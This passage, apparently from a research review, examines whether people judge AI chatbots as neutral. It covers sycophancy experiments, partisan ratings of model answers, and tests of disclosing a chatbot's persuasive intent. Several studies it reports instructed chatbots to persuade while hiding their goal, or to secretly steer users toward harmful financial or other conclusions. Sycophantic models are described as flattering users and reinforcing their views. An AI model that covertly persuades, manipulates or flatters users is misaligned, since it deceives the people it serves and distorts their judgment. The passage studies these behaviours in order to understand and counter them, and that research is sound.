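The third problem is that Ballot and colleagues gave the supposed humans elaborate backstories, for example that they were training journalists to discuss complicated topics. Such a story gave the humans an innocent reason to argue with people about vaccines, while the AI had no comparable reason. Participants may therefore have been responding to what they thought their partner wanted as much as to whether it was a machine.

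It is not clear why this experiment and the one by Boissin and colleagues produced conflicting results. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that people have become more cautious about AI as they have read about its faults and encountered them. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require repeating the same experiment on different topics and at different times.

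### A scientist and a chatbot

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI talking science*, that a human source had an advantage when giving health information. They asked 1,059 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants then saw a chat in which either "ChatAI", described as an AI-based chatbot, or a scientist called "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt" gave equivalent answers to questions about the risks.

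On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also rated the information as more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected people to see the chatbot as more objective, since a scientist might have personal opinions or interests, but people saw the scientist as more objective too.

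Greussing and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity explained nearly all of the scientist's advantage. That may be too strong, because ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related that the two scales may have measured much the same thing. A participant who simply respected professors would have rated Schmidt highly on both. Still, there is no sign that participants presumed the machine was more objective.

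The experiment also contradicts Sundar's expectation that a more human-like interface weakens the machine heuristic. People thought the information was more objective when the chat unfolded gradually, with typing indicators, than when it all appeared at once. This raised perceived objectivity about as much as replacing the chatbot with the scientist did, and the effect did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist. A gradual chat may therefore make a chatbot seem more objective for reasons that have little to do with its being a machine.

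However, a professor is a demanding comparison. ChatAI might well have seemed the more objective source if the study had compared it with a representative of the sunscreen manufacturer. The data also come from February 2024, when participants had less experience with chatbots, and participants did not ask ChatAI their own questions.

### The persuasion penalty and the AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared AI with human campaigners, who have an obvious motive. In their experiments on campaign outreach in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants imagined hearing from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot for a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. In the informational version, the source shared information, answered questions and left people to decide what to do with the answers. In the persuasive version, the source used persuasion techniques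 and adapted the arguments to what the person said.

The table shows the average effect of each change, in points on a seven-point scale. The persuasion penalty is the effect of making outreach persuasive rather than informational, and the AI penalty is the effect of using a chatbot rather than a person.

| Reaction to the outreach | Persuasion penalty, US | Persuasion penalty, UK | AI penalty, US | AI penalty, UK |
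|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Avoiding campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

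The penalties for persuasive intent and for using an AI are similar in size for most reactions, but not for perceived threat to freedom. Persuasive intent raised that threat by about half a standard deviation in both countries, while using an AI raised it by only 0.11 in the United States and 0.17 in the United Kingdom. People seem to object to campaign chatbots more because they consider them improper than because they feel pressured by them. An unplanned analysis supports this, as the AI penalty was larger than the persuasion penalty when people judged whether campaigns should operate this way.

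Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that the two penalties would reinforce each other, since an AI that tries to persuade might seem especially calculating. However, none of the six interactions was significant in the United States. Four were significant in the United Kingdom, but in the opposite direction to the prediction, with a smaller AI penalty when the outreach was openly persuasive. For example, the coefficients imply that using a chatbot worsened people's view of the organisation by 0.63 points when it offered information and by 0.33 when it tried to persuade. This may be because people who already disliked the persuasive outreach had less room to dislike it more.

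In both countries, people judged even the informational chatbot less favourably than a human campaigner on every measure except willingness to take part. This counts against the machine heuristic, because people who assume that machines are impartial should be particularly comfortable with a chatbot that only supplies information. Participants may have reasoned that a campaign would choose which information its chatbot supplied, just as those in Bigman and colleagues' hiring experiment took account of a sexist company behind an algorithm.

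The persuasion penalty may not be due to persuasive intent alone, because the persuasive version mentioned persuasion techniques and tailored arguments as well as the aim of changing the person's opinion. A campaigner who said only that she hoped to change someone's mind might have provoked a milder reaction. The AI penalty is easier to interpret, since only the identity of the campaigner changed. That penalty was larger on several measures, including views of the organisation in both countries, among people who considered AI risky.

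### What surveys say about trust and bias

Surveys also find considerable distrust of AI, but few ask whether chatbots are biased. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, roughly a quarter of them daily. More adults expect AI to affect society negatively than positively. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey that 40% think AI will harm society and 59% do not trust companies to manage it responsibly. Someone could hold both opinions and still think that a chatbot gives impartial advice about laptops.

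The closest question comes from The Center Square's *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news*, which surveyed 2,585 people in June 2026. It found that 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased" information about politics and current events. Because the question combines accuracy with bias, the result doesn't show how many people think chatbots take sides and how many think they get facts wrong. The second group might distrust a chatbot's figures without suspecting it of having a motive.

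People who use chatbots may also be more trusting than the general public. In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed chatbot users, who expressed "a general trust of AI chatbots" but a general distrust of news media. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that accuses chatbots of political bias, quotes these findings as a sign that users do not notice a slant. The interviews cannot show this, because people may have good reasons to trust a chatbot. But chatbots may benefit from comparison with sources people trust even less.

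### Distrust in general and trust in one's own assistant

Together, these studies make it implausible that the word "AI" automatically leads people to think a source is neutral. They are weaker evidence that people will be suspicious of an AI advisor they have chosen to consult. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants had cues that a helpful assistant usually lacks. They knew that the chatbot belonged to a campaign that disagreed with them and that it had contacted them uninvited, and half also knew that it would use persuasion techniques.

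A shopper who asks his usual chatbot which laptop to buy has none of this information. He may tell a pollster that he distrusts AI companies, and he may strongly disapprove of campaign chatbots, but neither opinion gives him an obvious reason to question this answer. Whether he has seen the chatbot make mistakes may matter more, as with algorithm aversion.

The same objection does not quite apply to the experiments by Greussing and colleagues and by Ballot and colleagues, because neither involved a political campaign. But participants in these experiments were not asking their own assistants for help either. Those in the German study read someone else's conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and those in the vaccine study talked to an AI that the researchers had assigned to argue against them.

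People can also be influenced by an AI they distrust. People in the vaccine study considered the AI less neutral and more threatening than a human, but it still reduced their confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 8 points relative to the control group. About 12% of them moved from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiments, people disapproved of campaign chatbots but were as willing to talk to one as to a human campaigner. Willingness was low for both, so the result partly reflects a reluctance to discuss politics with the other side. Someone who disapproves of a chatbot but talks to it anyway may still be persuaded by a long series of plausible claims.

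## Whether AI seems neutral because it is a machine or because it agrees

The AI in the vaccine experiment could not persuade people by agreeing with them, because the researchers had told it to argue against the participants' beliefs. Everyday chatbots are usually more agreeable. If the shopper says he is leaning towards the $1,200 laptop and his chatbot calls it a sensible choice, he may find the answer impartial because software produced it, or because it matches what he already believed.

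These explanations predict different reactions if the chatbot says that he would be wasting his money. If he assumes that machines are neutral, he should find this answer impartial too, but if he assumes that whoever agrees with him is neutral, he may start to wonder why the chatbot is pushing the cheaper model.

### Why agreement can look like objectivity

Naive realism is the belief that one sees the world as it really is. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described it in the 1990s as a chain of assumptions. People assume that they see things objectively, so they expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. They then assume that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

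People who think this way judge an adviser's neutrality by its conclusions, and they look for an explanation only when an adviser disagrees with them. If the adviser is a chatbot, they may doubt that it is uninformed or irrational and conclude instead that it is biased. A machine's reputation for competence could therefore make its disagreement look *more* biased. This is speculative, and a user who thinks a chatbot is competent might instead conclude that it is right.

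The hostile media effect is the tendency of people on both sides of a dispute to think the same news coverage is slanted against them. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 by showing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. Naive realism is one possible explanation. If I think the facts support my side, a report that treats both sides equally will seem unfair to mine.

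If people assume machines are neutral, a machine's byline should weaken this effect. The experiments on machine-written news described earlier produced conflicting results on whether it does.

### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

A more direct test is to use only AI advisers and vary whether they agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or validate users more than is warranted.

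*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a series of experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

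People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so being a machine was not enough to make a chatbot seem neutral. But the experiments had no human advisers for comparison, so they don't rule out that being a machine helps somewhat. A person who argued against gun control might have seemed even more biased than a chatbot that did.

Participants were right that the chatbots that disagreed with them were one-sided, since the researchers had instructed those chatbots to challenge people's views. But they failed to notice that the chatbots that agreed with them were also one-sided.

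Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that conversations with the sycophantic chatbot also made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so these results may not show much about how an ordinary chatbot affects political opinions.

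In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from information by having some chatbots support or challenge people's views with facts and others do so without them. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the disagreeable one did, but only when both supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people respond to the amount of information an AI provides. It also suggests that perceived neutrality could matter because someone who thinks a chatbot is unbiased has little reason to ask which facts it left out.

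### Advice about personal conflicts

The effect of agreement on perceived neutrality is less clear when people ask about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict with GPT-4o. Half talked to a version that treated their actions as justified, and half to one that treated their actions as unjustified. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the agreeable version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more. The experiment had no neutral version, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval.

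In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants also wrote down their impressions of the AI. Of those who had read a sycophantic AI's responses or talked to one, 7% called it objective or unbiased without being asked, compared with 8% of those whose AI had disagreed with them, a difference that was not significant. One participant in the sycophantic group praised "helpful guidance free from bias".

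These figures seem to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results, because disagreeing with users did not make the AI seem less objective to them. But the measure is crude. Most people who think an AI is objective won't say so unprompted, so a large difference in opinion could produce a small difference in mentions. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the comments, and instructed it to count praise for "not simply siding with the user". This could favor the disagreeable AI, because users would praise a sycophantic AI for this only if they didn't notice it was siding with them.

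The subject may also matter. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations. Someone who is unsure whether he behaved badly may welcome a critical answer as honest, whereas someone with a settled opinion on gun control is more likely to see criticism as partisan.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing the two explanations against each other in a separate experiment with 801 people. Participants imagined being in a dilemma, such as a dispute with relatives, in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply, supposedly written by either an AI or another person, that either took their side or did not. The agreeable reply made people feel more in the right by about 1.5 points, and whether they thought a human or an AI had written it made no significant difference.

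People rated the same replies higher in quality when they thought a person, rather than a machine, had written them. Their moral trust in the adviser, which covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity, was also 1.09 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7. Replies that agreed with them raised moral trust by 0.68 points. Moral trust is not the same as perceived neutrality, though, since people can think someone means well and still expect them to take sides.

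Sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which suggests that perceived objectivity increased its influence. However, the researchers did not assign this belief at random, so people may have called an adviser objective because it had convinced them.

Reminding people that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make it look more objective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner describing the chatbot as "AI, not human" had no detectable effect on how objective its answers seemed. This is weak evidence against the machine heuristic, since participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered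 perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations.

Users may find it hard to tell which explanation applies to them because chatbots agree so often. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In cases where Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a dozen quarrels may conclude that machines are fair because the chatbot agreed with him about most of them.

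### How people judge political answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant gave an opinion on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. Some answers were the models' defaults. For others, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to argue for one side only or to write a short paragraph for each side.

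The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong agreement.

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
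| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People preferred answers that argued for their own side, but that does not show they found those answers neutral. Their agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" is better evidence. On average, it was at most 2% lower for the answer that gave both sides than for the one that argued only for the participant's own side, so people thought a one-sided answer they agreed with was about as fair as a balanced one.

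Ratings of approval, bias, fairness and trust were strongly correlated. Stray and colleagues think they reflect a single underlying attitude, which they call ideologically motivated approval. If so, people who call an answer unbiased may mean little more than that they like it. Participants may also have given similar answers because the seven statements they rated were similar.

Both sides generally approved of the balanced answers, so an AI can seem fair without agreeing with the user. These results don't support a strong version of the hostile media effect, in which both sides should have found the balanced answers unfair. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. One participant also objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin", which is close to a statement of naive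 realism.

People can nevertheless recognise a slant that favours their own side. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

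Democrats did not see these answers as neutral, so agreement does not always look like objectivity. The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. A Democrat can recognise that an answer on carbon taxes favours the Democratic position and still consider it fair because she thinks that position is correct. Asking people to compare two answers for partisan slant also encourages them to look for it, and someone reading a single reply has less reason to.

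Both studies found that instructions could make a model seem more neutral. The Polarization Research Lab found that a simple request for neutrality reduced the perceived left-wing slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. In Stray and colleagues' data, asking GPT for both sides nearly closed the gap in approval between liberals and conservatives. Liberals' approval fell from 0.72 to 0.69, while conservatives' rose from 0.60 to 0.68.

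The source was always an AI, so these changes came from what it wrote. But equal approval from both sides isn't enough for an AI to seem neutral, since both may be equally unimpressed. Grok's default answers had almost no gap in approval between the two sides, but liberals approved of them much less than of the other models' default answers.

### Accuracy, tone and trust

An AI designed to be objective may lose users' trust if they experience its objectivity as disagreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, and remain respectful. Two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

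In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. Yet people trusted the accuracy-first version less (3.73 out of 5, against 4.26) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. They did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the version without special instructions, perhaps because that version was already agreeable. On three sets of questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

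Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants first read an assessment in which experts recommended the budget, then questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating the risks. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for some people it added praise and emojis, for some it explained the arguments with references to their job or hobbies, and for some it did both.

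The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but with both it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

These findings are compatible, because "neutral" refers to tone in one study and "objective" to content in the other. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant could challenge opinions that people already held about familiar issues. Yazan and colleagues' assistant argued about an invented city. It often contradicted participants, because most had sided with the experts a few minutes earlier, but probably not on anything they cared about. A plain tone may help an adviser seem competent when the user has no strong opinion, but make little difference when the user feels that the adviser is taking the other side.

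The studies also measured different things. Naveed and Fain found that people trusted the accuracy-first assistant less, but found no significant difference in how often they changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Yazan and colleagues found differences in persuasion but no significant effect of warmth or personal references on trust. Despite the differences in persuasion, the assistant's style had no detectable effect on decisions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant.

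Neither study isolates perceived neutrality. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked how the assistant expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made the assistant seem to be trying to persuade people, but they did not test this. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that content matters more than tone. In another of their experiments, a reply that agreed with people made them feel more in the right whether it was warm or matter-of-fact.

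### Influence with and against the user's views

If an AI seems neutral largely because it agrees with the user, some kinds of influence should arouse less suspicion than others. An AI that reinforces what a user already thinks should still seem neutral to him. One that fills a gap in his knowledge should mostly seem neutral too, because he has no opinion for it to contradict. An AI that opposes a firm opinion should seem much less neutral, whether or not he thinks machines are usually objective.

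Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment fits this prediction, since people objected to the assistant's slant more often when it contradicted their views. Even then, most did not object, so disagreement makes people more likely to notice a slant but doesn't ensure that they will.

The prediction has different consequences for a shop and a political campaign. A retailer's chatbot can recommend the expensive model to a shopper who knows little about laptops without contradicting him. A campaign's chatbot that tries to convert opponents has to tell them that they are wrong. It would arouse less suspicion by encouraging supporters to act. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that when an AI asked people to sign petitions, most of the effect was among supporters.

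An AI that seems biased can still change people's opinions. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots moderated people's attitudes even though people considered them highly biased. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats who talked to a conservative-leaning model became more supportive of conservative positions than those who talked to a neutral one. Republicans who talked to the conservative model did not change significantly, probably because they already agreed with it. People who agree with an AI may trust it most but be least able to shift further toward its views, so a small change in their opinions is poor evidence that its influence is weak.

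Researchers in these experiments also decided which chatbot each person talked to. When Rathje and colleagues let participants choose, the participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots. Outside the laboratory, someone who finds a chatbot biased can switch to another. Perceived neutrality may therefore affect whether people keep using a chatbot more than whether its arguments persuade them, and a chatbot that agrees with them will have many more opportunities to influence them.

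## Whether people resist once the AI's intent is disclosed

A chatbot that agrees with its users gives them little reason to look for a motive, but someone else could reveal it. Regulators can require two kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure means telling users that they are dealing with an AI or with AI-generated content. Intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been set up to persuade them of, and possibly how. The persuasion knowledge model implies that people can resist persuasion only once they recognise it. If that is right, intent disclosure should restore some of their resistance, while identity disclosure should help only those who would otherwise have mistaken the chatbot for a person.

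Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. Political advertisements must be labeled as such and name their sponsor, and advertisers who use personal data to target people must tell them the main criteria and logic behind the selection. But this regulation doesn't govern chatbots, so neither rule requires a retailer whose chatbot is talking to a shopper to disclose that it wants to sell him a $1,200 laptop.

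### One chatbot and three disclosures

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested both kinds of notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each person rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing this goal. They took the policies from Hackenburg and colleagues' large study of AI persuasion, mostly choosing ones on which AI had been especially persuasive.

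One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. This group had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

The third group saw the same card, but with added text saying that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide this goal, and which position it would argue for. The card also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions and said that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. The banner also stated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion. The server that ran the chatbot never received information about which card a person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

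| Disclosure | People | Shift towards the chatbot's position | Knew they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points | 99% | 15.5% |

### Why the AI label made no difference

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test because a non-significant difference doesn't show that a label has no effect; the experiment may be too small to detect one. Before collecting data, they decided to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, as practically no difference. They then separately tested the claims that the label reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points and that it increased persuasion by at least that much. If the data contradict both claims, only smaller effects remain plausible.

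The data contradicted both. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. So the label probably changed the chatbot's effect by no more than about a sixth. This is considerably stronger evidence than Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, which could not rule out a reduction of almost a third.

People noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But they already knew that they were talking to an AI. Even without a label, 98% said that they had been talking to one, and 29.5% of this group falsely remembered having seen a label.

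Nearly everyone in all three groups believed they were talking to a machine. If people do trust machines more, all three groups would have done so equally, which limits what the result can show about the machine heuristic. The label might also matter more in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote a post.

Giving people more detail about the AI's role doesn't necessarily make them more wary either. Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, studied advertisements made with AI. People liked an advertisement more when they thought it explained clearly what AI had contributed, because the way it was made then seemed more credible. Such an explanation covers how the advertiser made the advertisement, but not what the advertiser wants. That motive is obvious in an advertisement, but the motive behind a chatbot's answer may not be.

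### How much persuasion survived

Disclosing the AI's intent halved the average shift, from 12.6 points to 6.3. Adjusting for initial attitudes gives a slightly larger reduction of 6.77 points, or 54% of the shift without disclosure. The confidence interval for this reduction runs from 4.36 to 9.19 points, or roughly 35% to 73% of that shift. The estimated shift was smaller with disclosure for all 60 policies.

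These percentages assume that the chatbot caused the entire shift. The experiment had no group that rated a policy twice without discussing it, and some people may have changed their ratings because they guessed the researchers expected it. If 2 points of the shift would have happened anyway, the chatbot's effect would have been 10.6 points without the disclosure and 4.3 with it, a reduction of 59%.

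Some of the persuasive effect may have remained after disclosure because some people did not take in the card. Only 79.1% of those who saw the intent disclosure remembered it correctly. In an unplanned analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among people who remembered it, which would leave a shift of 4 or 5 points. This estimate assumes that the card had no effect on anyone who forgot it, but someone could have become wary after reading the card and forgotten it by the end of the survey.

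Some of the persuasion that remained despite the disclosure may have been reasonable, and so not a failure of the disclosure. A person who knows that a chatbot is meant to change his mind can still reasonably change it after learning something new, and an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate. Some people may also have rejected good arguments because of the disclosure. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, so it can't show whether they ended up better founded.

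### Evidence on how the disclosure worked

Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge, which covered their awareness of the chatbot's attempt to persuade them. They also found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62 points) and reported more counterarguing (by 0.49). They felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Anger hardly differed, and averaged less than 2 out of 7 in every group.

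This resembles older research on forewarning, in which people seemed to resist more by thinking of counterarguments than by getting annoyed. People's messages to the chatbot also suggest this, since about twice as many openly disagreed after the intent disclosure.

None of this proves that counterarguing caused the resistance. Participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so people who had not been persuaded may have inferred that they had been arguing back. The persuasion knowledge questions asked whether the chatbot had been trying to influence people's opinions, but the card had just told participants that it would, so a high score may show only that they had read the card. Interfering directly with counterarguing, for example by giving some people a distracting task during the chat, would provide stronger evidence. If the disclosure then stopped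 producing resistance, counterarguing would be a much more convincing explanation.

### A campaign's chatbot and a bundled disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so the AI did not seem like a neutral helper even to the group without a disclosure. In that group, people who began with a neutral opinion still scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, above the midpoint. The disclosure card therefore confirmed and sharpened a suspicion that many participants probably already had.

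It is unclear how the result would change with an assistant that people had chosen to consult. The disclosure would surprise them more, so it might have a larger effect. But people who have relied on an assistant for months might not take the disclosure seriously.

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, and any of these could have produced the effect. An instruction to hide its purpose is itself a reason to distrust the chatbot, so a campaign that never gave one might lose less influence by admitting its aim. The experiment can't show whether a single sentence such as "This assistant promotes our products" would produce the same effect.

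Campaigns have little incentive to provide such a notice voluntarily, because people who saw it considered the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of 7) and were more in favour of penalising the campaign (by 0.35). A notice is also only as reliable as its writer, and people may start to ignore it after seeing it many times. For these reasons, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that intent disclosures should be binding and auditable.

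### Disclosing the aim of an apparent helper

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a disclosure with an AI that seemed to be giving ordinary advice. They had 488 Americans discuss an everyday topic with a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might steer them towards high-risk decisions.

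About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. People could click a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

Belief in the conclusion the chatbot was pushing rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the disclosures and by 3.3 with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. So disclosure can restore resistance to an AI in a helpful role, even when it isn't part of a campaign.

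A notice in a real product may not have the same effect, for two reasons. The interface repeatedly described the chatbot as manipulative, which is an accusation as well as information, and some participants may have adjusted their answers to what the researchers seemed to expect. The interface also used the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outsider wouldn't have. When Smith and colleagues had another AI identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators.

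People who saw the disclosures rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives. They did so in 4.6% of their messages, argued against its claims in 28.4%, and carried on without any sign of resistance in 40.5%. They were less willing to act on the advice than people who saw no disclosures, but this difference (0.52 standard deviations) was smaller than the difference in trust (0.84).

### Warnings that did not work

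Other warnings have changed what people think of an AI without clearly reducing its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues warned some participants about sycophancy, which lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. The warning did not significantly change how much they felt they were in the right about their conflict, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Adding that sycophancy can harm relationships and well-being did not help either.

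This result is less conclusive than the one for the AI label. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, but the confidence intervals for both warnings include reductions of about 0.2 in how much people felt they were in the right, so a small benefit is still possible. The warnings also described a tendency of the chatbot without mentioning any aim. And people have little reason to argue against a chatbot that tells them they behaved well.

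The warnings about opinionated writing assistants also failed, and they had the same limitation. They described a flaw in the AI but did not disclose anyone's plan to persuade people.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people learn a chatbot's method of persuasion. The chatbot argued against people's opinions while receiving readings of their heart rate and pupil size from a virtual reality headset. People found it less persuasive after learning about the readings, but how far their opinions moved did not clearly change. The study had only 24 participants. The disclosure also always came halfway through, so people may have been getting tired of the arguments.

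### The conflict with the eBook experiment

The failure of the warning and "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' eBook experiment is the most puzzling, because those participants did learn about a commercial aim.

In the table, the effect for the eBook experiment is the increase over the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the assistant put it first but did not argue for it.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Share removed |
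|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim, method and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Smith and colleagues | Its tactics and hidden incentives | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books it promotes | 34.4 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points | 17% (not significant) |

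The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The eBook labels could have removed up to 44% of the effect, given their wide confidence interval, and the range for the policy experiment starts at about 35%, so chance could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. At least four other explanations are possible, and none of these experiments tested them against each other.

**Prior opinions.** Someone who learns that a chatbot is trying to change their view of a policy can return to their earlier view. The book buyers had no earlier choice to return to, and nearly everything they knew about the books came from the assistant. But Smith and colleagues deliberately offered participants topics on which they had weak beliefs and little confidence, and disclosure still worked very well. So people probably don't need a firm opinion to resist, although these participants had at least rated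 their belief beforehand.

Low stakes alone seem unlikely to explain why the eBook and policy experiments had different results. Forewarning works best on topics that matter to people, and choosing a mediocre novel does little harm, which fits the eBook result. But in the policy experiment, the disclosure halved the effect even though people rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100 on average.

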